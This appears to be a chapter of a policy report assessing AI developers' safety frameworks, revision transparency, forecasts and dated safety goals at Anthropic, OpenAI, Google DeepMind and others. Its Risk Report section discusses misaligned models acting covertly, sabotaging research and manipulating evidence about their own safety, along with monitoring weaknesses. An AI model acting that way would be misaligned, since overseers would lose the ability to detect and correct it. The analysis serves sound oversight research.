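The SaferAI researchers scored only whether a framework contained a commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had kept their commitments. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. For evidence, they used only material that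 the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the first can be right, because the other five companies each scored at most two thirds, so the average cannot exceed about 21 percent.

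A zero in this study means that the company did not publish enough evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and with one exception, the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would therefore receive the same zero as a company with no security.

High scores can also mislead. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies without such models counted as meeting it. The average among the eight companies that had them was 84 percent. Scores based only on company documents also cannot show what a company does on balance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because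 of its partnerships with child safety groups, even though, as they note, the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A promise to publish by a deadline is much easier to check, because publishing the document fulfills it. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 Index had signed the agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, two of them, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, had still not published a framework by June 3, 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. xAI published a draft on February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and a finished version in August, so whether it met the deadline depends on whether a draft counts.

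A company that missed the deadline broke its promise, but it may still have a policy. Z.ai told the Institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework either, but they never signed the Seoul commitments, so the deadline did not apply to them.

### Changes that developers do not announce

A claim table goes out of date when a developer rewrites its framework. The Midas Project's Watchtower records unannounced edits. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much of a revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post.

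Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions, giving nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and he traced twelve of these pairs for his main results. For each commitment in the earlier version, he recorded whether the later one kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. He also recorded new commitments, which brought the total to 710 entries. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, how much the developer had to disclose, or what happened as a consequence.

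He then asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account would know that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change, it was partly announced. If an account existed but didn't identify the change at all, it was silent. These codes give two measures:

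strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes

lenient rate = silent / material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs had an account. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both, was 64 percent (252/392), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 59 to 69 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30 percent. The table gives the results for each pair, with xAI's four pairs combined.

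| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
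| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to slightly less than half of all material changes. Including new commitments makes an especially large difference for Meta's revision, which added 57 and weakened, removed or moved only 11. However, a simple count doesn't measure importance, and new commitments may be less important than the ones they replace.

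Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

One of Google DeepMind's changes made a threshold harder for outsiders to test. Its framework had described the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version compared progress only with "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have compared the old threshold with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but the new wording gives neither a multiple nor a baseline period.

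Longer accounts left about the same share of changes unannounced as shorter ones, but accounts that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unannounced. A redline, which is a copy of the text with every edit marked, was the surest way to disclose changes. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the two prose accounts published with it would have left two of the five unannounced on the strict measure. Redlined revisions have no unannounced changes by definition, so he left them out of the overall rates.

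A version number does not always identify which text was in force. Developers changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anyone building a claim table should therefore save a dated copy of each document and compare the full texts, using the developer's account of the changes only to decide where to look.

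### How reliable the coding is

One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, which led to one correction. He also had the model repeat the whole task three times without access to the earlier codes. The repeats agreed closely with one another but less well with his codes on whether a change was announced, so he re-examined 249 disputed entries. He also had those entries coded blind by fresh copies of the model.

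These checks changed 125 of the codes for how a change was announced, 84 of them from silent to partly announced. The strict rate treats those two codes alike, so the 84 corrections did not affect it, but on their own they lowered the lenient rate by about 21 percentage points. The 30 percent figure depends heavily on how generously a coder reads a sentence like "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive".

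The strict rate depends on a different judgment, whether an account has enough detail for a change to count as fully announced. Zhu gave a sample of 50 entries to two other Claude models. They agreed with him almost perfectly on which changes were material, but less on how the changes were announced, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 and 0.60. An alpha of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent under Zhu's codes. These results suggest that more than half of material changes were not fully announced, and that the second digit of the 64 percent means little.

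Zhu was the only human coder. He also wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the outcome and settled the disagreements. Models from one family may misread entries in the same way, so their agreement could overstate how reliable the codes are. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study. Its rates are close to the overall figure, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism, but using a model from another developer as a coder would be a useful check, and using an independent human coder would be a better one. Either would be fairly easy to arrange because Zhu has released his data and coding instructions.

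### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

The next table applies the claim table to four developers, using the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to June 2026, its 2025 evidence on timelines, and Zhu's record of revisions. "Missing" means the Institute's evidence on safety strategies and leaders' statements contains no such claim, though the company may have made one elsewhere. The table leaves out compute plans because the Institute doesn't collect them.

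| Developer | Dated capability forecast | Latest safety framework | Rule if safeguards fall short | Dated safety milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AGI before 2030 is "plausible" (research paper, April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | No commitment to pause; earlier versions had one | Missing |
| Meta | Missing | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 2026 | Continue development "with mitigations"; the earlier version said to stop | Missing |
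| xAI | Missing | Risk Management Framework, June 2026 | August 2025 version: shut the system down until there is a targeted response | Missing |
| Z.ai | Human-level AGI in 2029–2034 (executive, May 2024) | None published | Missing | Publish a framework by February 2025; missed |

Google DeepMind has the most usable forecast of the four. According to the Future of Life Institute, its researchers defined AGI in a safety paper as a system about as capable as the top 1 percent of skilled adults, and called its arrival before 2030 plausible. Reading "plausible" as 10 to 50 percent gives a range for F. The paper describes its safety plan as a roadmap with many open research problems and gives no date or probability for solving them, so G is missing and nobody can check whether the plan fits the forecast.

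The company's framework has also become harder to contradict. The first version said that Google DeepMind "would put on hold" development or deployment if safeguards weren't ready. The second said that a response "may involve" doing so, and the third dropped the idea. If a capability arrived early and its safeguard late, the company would have had to stop or break its commitment under the first version, but it could continue without contradicting the third. Because a developer can become more consistent by deleting commitments, anyone who reports the result of a consistency check should also report which commitments the developer has removed.

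Meta's entries are mostly about policy. Its new framework commits the company to publishing a specification of how its models should behave, but this can't count as a milestone in the table without a date. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models are safer than closed ones, but in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. The statements are a year apart, so they show a change of position rather than an inconsistency.

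xAI shows why the speaker's name belongs in the table. Elon Musk, who leads the company, told a court in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but the Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no safety research published by the company. If Musk believes what he says, this looks like a mismatch between belief and conduct. But he was speaking for himself, and he may think that a rival would be worse. A more direct tension involves his prediction that AI will be in charge in the long term. xAI committed in August 2025 to shutting down a dangerous system, which presupposes that people are still able to. "Long-term" has no date, so the two claims can't be tested against each other. Nor can the table show whether the shutdown commitment survives, because xAI has revised its framework twice since then, with 53 material changes and no published account of them.

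The only timeline for Z.ai comes from Liu Jiang, an executive who spoke at a conference in May 2024, when the company was called Zhipu AI. He said that AGI would reach the level of an ordinary person within five to ten years, and that the company had begun an initiative on "superalignment", keeping AI that surpasses humans aligned with human values. By the end of May 2026 the Institute had found no technical safety papers from Z.ai. The initiative may have produced only internal work, but outsiders have no published results to compare with the forecast. The company's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Signing it is consistent with building AI in the meantime, provided that Z.ai stops short of superintelligence.

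The table contains no proven contradictions among published forecasts and plans. This is weak evidence of consistency because only Google DeepMind and Z.ai have a dated forecast, and none of the four developers has a future safety milestone to compare with one.

### The bias against openness

A developer that publishes more gives outsiders more opportunities to find a contradiction. Suppose a checker looks for twelve claims from each company, and one company has published ten of them while another has published two. The first company has 45 pairs of claims to compare, and the second has one. If each pair independently had a 5 percent chance of conflicting, the first company would have a 90 percent chance of at least one conflict and the second a 5 percent chance, even though they were equally careful.

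In Zhu's results, xAI has no silent revision rate because it published no account of any of its four revisions, while Microsoft, which published an account listing six changes, has the worst rate. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as unannounced, the overall strict rate would rise from 64 to 71 percent and the lenient rate from 30 to 43 percent. A company's openness can also differ between documents. Anthropic has redlined most revisions of its main safety policy, but it withdrew three earlier versions of a companion document, so readers can't check that document's changelog against the old texts.

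Other studies have the opposite bias. Wang and colleagues gave no credit without published evidence, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Companies that publish little score worse under these methods but better under a count of contradictions. Averaging the two kinds of score would not solve the problem, because readers could not tell whether a company with a middling score had published inconsistent claims or very few claims.

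A better solution is to publish a separate disclosure score. The checker would fix a list of events in advance and report the share for which each developer has given a date and a confidence level, alongside the counts of conflicts and untestable comparisons. In the example above, the open company would have 21 untestable pairs out of 66 and the secretive one would have 65, so readers could see that the second company's clean record is not evidence of careful planning. Requiring a date and a confidence level also keeps a company from raising its score by publishing many vague claims.

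The Index grades information sharing separately, then averages that grade with those for the other domains to produce an overall grade. For information sharing in 2026, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. Besides disclosure, this grade reflects a company's position on regulation, whether it answered the Institute's survey, and whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement that the Institute organized and Z.ai's chief executive signed. Readers who want to know how much a company has disclosed would need a narrower score.

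Developers and governments could also make the claims easier to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also recommend that each commitment apply only to companies whose business it fits, and that companies report publicly on what they have done, perhaps after six months. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and its direction, which goes further than the explanations that European and Californian rules require. He suggests that a redline would be enough, but acknowledges that it can bury important changes among trivial edits. Researchers who score frameworks can also name the version they scored and score the framework again after each revision, without developers' cooperation.

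## Anthropic's forecast of automated research and its dated safety goals

Google DeepMind and Z.ai had published dated forecasts but no future safety milestones to compare them with. Anthropic publishes both on one page, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will push its departments to work together and encourage other developers to write their own roadmaps. The public version is redacted, but full-time employees can read the whole text.

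### The policy behind the roadmap

Anthropic created the roadmap in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, traces this commitment to the original 2023 policy. In that policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

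Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a table that lists, separately for each capability threshold, what the company plans to do alone and what it recommends to the whole industry. The threshold for automated research is AI that can do the work of leading research teams or greatly speed it up, which is the same capability that the roadmap forecasts.

At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including hostile states and malicious employees, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models could not cause one themselves. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Anthropic's own plan is more modest and includes experimental security projects, monitoring of all important AI development inside the company, alignment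 assessments, better internal testing of safeguards, and Risk Reports that outsiders review. Anthropic expects to carry out this plan whatever its competitors do, but says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

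Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model that meets the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their protections. Neither rule applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the case the collective action argument is about. In version 3.1, which took effect in April, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

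Zvi objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The objection is largely right, although outside reviewers can now publicly disagree with Anthropic's arguments. The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research. But the timing does not show why Anthropic made the change, and the collective action argument has to be judged on its merits.

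Like Google DeepMind's revisions, the change makes the policy harder to contradict, because Anthropic can now often continue when a capability arrives before adequate safeguards do.

### The goals and their outcomes

The table lists every goal Anthropic has put on the roadmap, based on the roadmap's log and the archive of former goals. "Open" means Anthropic had reported no outcome by the October 19, 2026 revision.

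| Goal | Original date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished March 29; on May 5, Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Start "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Replaced by the next two goals | Logged as met April 2 |
| Moonshot: plan a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
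| Moonshot: prototype for proving which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Renamed when completed | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Logged as met July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded July 10 | Partly met; retired October 19 |
| Internal red-teaming that matches outside testers | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed October 6, 2026 |
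| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| "Leveling up across the board" in security | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added October 19 | Open |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Set October 19 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Set October 19 | Open |

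The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses, in this case ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already paid outsiders to look for these, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. However, the comparison covered only the filters for biological weapons, and Anthropic graded the result itself.

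Results on the alignment goal were more mixed. Anthropic kept the public Constitution up to date, and its assessments now routinely use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. But it tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

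Anthropic stated its confidence in several goals when it set them, which few developers do. According to the archive, it was "highly confident" about the data report and starting the moonshot projects, and it did both. It had only moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal, which it completed almost three months early. It had high confidence in the parts of the alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability, including the testing of alignment arguments, which fell short. This record is much too short to show whether Anthropic's confidence is well calibrated, but a longer record of this kind could.

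### Testing the goals against the forecast

Anthropic considers it plausible that the automated research threshold will be reached "as soon as early 2027", taken here to mean by the end of March. It expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then.

"Most" is easy to satisfy. Anthropic could accomplish most of the goals in either its May roadmap or its current one without finishing the security work due on July 1, 2027. The May roadmap had seven goals, counting the moonshot projects as one. Anthropic had met three of them by October 19, so meeting either of the two due on January 1, 2027 would make four. The current roadmap has five goals, and four are due by January 15. Anthropic can meet one of those four, the framework on the pace of development, even by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

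The work Anthropic expects to have done by then includes the moonshot projects, red-teaming, attack investigations, monitoring, policy proposals and measures to uphold the Constitution. It does not include the July security goal, and neither does the company's plan for automated research in version 3.0. The July date therefore doesn't contradict the expectation, but the capability may arrive before the security goal is met. The gap looks larger because Anthropic recommends that the industry have strong security at the same threshold. Anthropic has not said that the July goal would reach that level even if completed on time.

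The misfit is more serious the higher the probability meant by "plausible", again read as 10 to 50 percent. Suppose Anthropic wanted at most a 5 percent chance that the capability would arrive before the security work was complete. Since this chance is at least F − G, Anthropic would need to be at least 5 percent sure of finishing by the end of March if "plausible" means 10 percent, and at least 45 percent sure if it means 50 percent. The lower figure is easy to believe, but the higher one would mean that Anthropic thought it had nearly even odds of finishing three months early, which would make July an odd date to publish.

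In Anthropic's defense, the goal consists of many separate improvements, and much of the protection could be in place by March. But on October 19 Anthropic added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms to the goal without moving the July deadline. It aims to finish only "a strong majority" of the improvements by then.

The forecast is also ambiguous, since it covers dramatic acceleration as well as full automation. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined the acceleration more precisely. A model would reach the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, though with a wide range. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section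 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed an early-warning threshold.

An early-warning threshold may be lower than the forecast's, so crossing it would not show that the forecast came true. But if the doubling by October counts as dramatic acceleration, the capability arrived when Anthropic had met only three of its seven goals from May, and its expectation was wrong. If only full automation counts, Anthropic still has time to meet the others. This ambiguity matters more than the meaning of "most", and Anthropic could remove it by giving separate dates for acceleration and full automation.

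The list of expected work still includes the measures from the retired alignment goal, although the list is supposed to describe goals that appear earlier on the page and this one no longer does. Anthropic may well carry out those measures, because the audits continue. The moonshot and red-teaming goals have also disappeared from that part of the page, but Anthropic completed those. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four priority areas without a dated goal. All that remains is a plan to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on a new version.

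Another statement is out of date. Under a heading dated February 22, 2026, the roadmap describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk, which is closely related, from "very low" to "low". The heading dates the older estimate to February, so the roadmap doesn't contradict the August estimate, but a reader who consulted only the October roadmap would get the wrong impression.

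Several other changes are honest updates. Anthropic postponed the moonshot plan ten days before it was due, gave its reason, and met most of the new goal on time. In May it said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed", but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Building prototypes in between could reasonably have changed its mind.

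The July rewording of the alignment goal is less clear-cut. Anthropic had planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes, and now counts the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. It called this a clarification, though the new wording can allow more time. Anthropic described both versions in the log, so readers can judge whether the change is only a clarification.

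Retiring the goal altogether was also partly honest updating, because Anthropic said what it had not done and explained why it stopped the data checks. But it gave no reason for testing its alignment arguments less than planned, and it retired the goal 18 days after the deadline. The roadmap commits Anthropic to try to avoid weakening goals merely because it can't achieve them. Without a reason for the reduced testing, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic kept that commitment.

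### When a claim of low risk expires

Anthropic's forecast also affects how long its safety assessments remain valid. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model called Model 2. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low.

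In October, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

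The Risk Report's argument has several parts. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment existed, its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A simplified calculation shows how much can depend on the models' limited abilities:

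risk = P(misaligned) × P(capable, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both).

With invented values of 5, 10 and 40 percent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.2 percent. If a more capable model raised the second value to 90 percent and nothing else changed, the risk would be 1.8 percent, nine times as high. Without better safeguards, Anthropic would have to reduce the chance of misalignment from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent to bring the risk back to 0.2 percent. Such a reduction would be hard to demonstrate, because METR's reviewers found the evidence against misalignment inadequate for confident conclusions.

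A model that could do the work of a top research team would probably also be much better at sabotaging that work. The claim of low risk in July is consistent with the forecast, but its main argument would therefore no longer hold if the forecast came true. If the chance that it comes true by the end of March 2027 is 10 to 50 percent, the chance that the July argument still holds then is at most 50 to 90 percent. That chance could be lower, because models may learn to act covertly before they can automate research.

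Anthropic recognized part of this problem in version 3.0. It wrote that once AI systems automate research, they might also produce much of the evidence about their own safety and be able to manipulate it. Developers would then need much stronger evidence. Anthropic did not say when its existing risk assessments would stop being good enough.

The moment may also be hard to notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary, points out that by August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy for its models. Safeguards can also be officially in place without fully working. The same commentary notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons.

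A consistent plan would have the July assessment expire when a model reaches the automated research threshold, or earlier if tests can no longer rule that out. It would describe the replacement argument, which could not rely on the models being too weak to do harm. It would also specify what Anthropic will do if that argument isn't ready, such as stop using the model in its own research. Under Version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, if the decision relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' risks. But Version 3.0 requires a delay only in the two situations described earlier, so the plan would also need to cover what happens when a close competitor has weak safeguards.

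Anthropic would have to finish the replacement argument before the capability arrived. Version 3.0 asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, so they would need the argument by March 1, 2027, to complete a review by March 31. By March 1, the monitoring due in January might be in place, but the security work due in July probably would not be complete. Anthropic would have to show that the risk is acceptable with only the protections in place by then, or say that it will wait for the rest.

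Pausing releases would not be enough. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause fits the concern behind the roadmap and shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back when its policy may not require it to. But Anthropic thinks misaligned models are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through use by customers. A model that automates Anthropic's research would end the July assessment whether or not it was released.

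Anthropic could address this in its next Risk Report, which is due by mid-February 2027 if it keeps to the three-to-six-month interval set in version 3.0. That date falls before the end of the period in which Anthropic thinks automated research could plausibly arrive.

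## OpenAI's research automation targets and its safety statements

Anthropic's safety goals have dates, so outsiders can compare them with its forecast. OpenAI has given dates for automating its own research but none for the safety work this would require. In 2023 it did set a date for such work, and what happened to that plan shows how specific a claim has to be before anyone can check it.

### The Superalignment plan of 2023

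OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI believed superintelligence "could arrive this decade". It aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning such systems within four years, by July 2027, and dedicated 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to the effort.

The two dates were compatible, since the safety deadline came two and a half years before the end of 2029. The calculation for Anthropic's security goal applies here too. If "could" meant a 10 to 50 percent chance, OpenAI had to be at least 5 to 45 percent sure of having a solution by the end of 2029 to keep the chance of superintelligence without one to at most 5 percent. It called the goal incredibly ambitious but was optimistic about reaching it, so even 45 percent is believable. OpenAI also let others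 judge its success, since its evidence would have to convince the machine learning and safety community.

The announcement gave no schedule for the compute pledge, which should have been the easiest claim to check because outsiders would not have had to wait until 2027. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one source, the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, 5 percent of the first year's amount would have been only about 0.6 percent of the fourth year's.

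In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that executives had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

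This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was not on course to keep its pledge, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it. On the most lenient reading, most of the compute wasn't due until the year starting in July 2026. OpenAI had also dedicated the compute to the problem, not only to this team, and expected many teams to contribute. If OpenAI had pledged a certain number of chip-hours per quarter, it would have been clear within months whether it was keeping its pledge. OpenAI could have reported these figures easily, because it already reassessed its compute budgets every quarter.

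### Dates for an intern and a researcher

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) shared its internal goals for automating research. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called both dates "plausible" and said OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes a recap in which he added that OpenAI might "totally fail at this goal". The dates are therefore targets, accompanied by a forecast of perhaps a 10 to 50 percent chance of meeting them.

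The 2028 target for an automated researcher doesn't fit the Superalignment plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and then use it to help align superintelligence by July 2027. The new target is eight months after that deadline. But OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team more than a year before the livestream, so it had most likely abandoned the deadline, and a fair claim table would not list the mismatch as a contradiction.

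The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes five layers of safety that Pachocki presented in the livestream, ranging from a model's values to protections around the whole system. OpenAI gave dates for its research and figures for its data center commitments, but it gave no dates for the safety layers and announced no new deadline for solving alignment.

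OpenAI has described both targets differently over time. The table compares the descriptions in the livestream, in a March 2026 interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, and in *Research acceleration* (2026), the September 6 post in which OpenAI announced that it had met the first target.

| Date | Research intern, due September 2026 | AI researcher, due March 2028 |
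|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a lot of compute | "Fully automated"; completes larger research projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | Handles tasks that would take a person a few days | Many agents working independently on complex problems, from math to politics, while people set the goals |
| September 2026 | Handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

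The October description of the intern is about its effect on researchers, whereas the September one is about the tasks it can do. A system could fit either description without fitting the other. It could complete tasks lasting days without speeding anyone up, if checking its work took people as long as doing it themselves, or it could speed people up a great deal by doing only short tasks.

Pachocki had mentioned tasks of a few days six months earlier, so OpenAI did not invent the new standard when it judged itself. "Skilled researcher" is also a stricter comparison than "person". The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" make the target easier to meet, though they reasonably describe an intern's work.

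### Whether OpenAI's measurements support the claim

OpenAI's most widely reported figure is that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI agent. The figure measures running time rather than output, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of research output. Hours an agent spends pursuing a mistake count the same as hours that lead to a discovery. The figure also doesn't show how long the tasks were, since 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours, could be one long task or fifty half-hour ones.

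Other figures have the same problem. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

OpenAI's data on task success are more relevant. The company used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

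The definition of the intern allows for this, because a system under human direction can receive help. But longer tasks probably need more help. Suppose a typical task in this group takes six hours and half of the successful ones need no intervention. A three-day task, at 24 working hours, is as long as four of these. If each quarter independently had the same 50 percent chance of needing no help, only 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, of successful three-day tasks would need none. This estimate is rough because the newest models may do better than the six-month average, and the need for help may not grow in proportion to a task's length.

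The figures in OpenAI's text show that its researchers use agents heavily and with increasing success, but none is for tasks lasting several days, so they provide little support for that part of the definition. The claim may still be true, because a system that completes a few such tasks "can" carry them out, even if it usually fails or needs frequent corrections.

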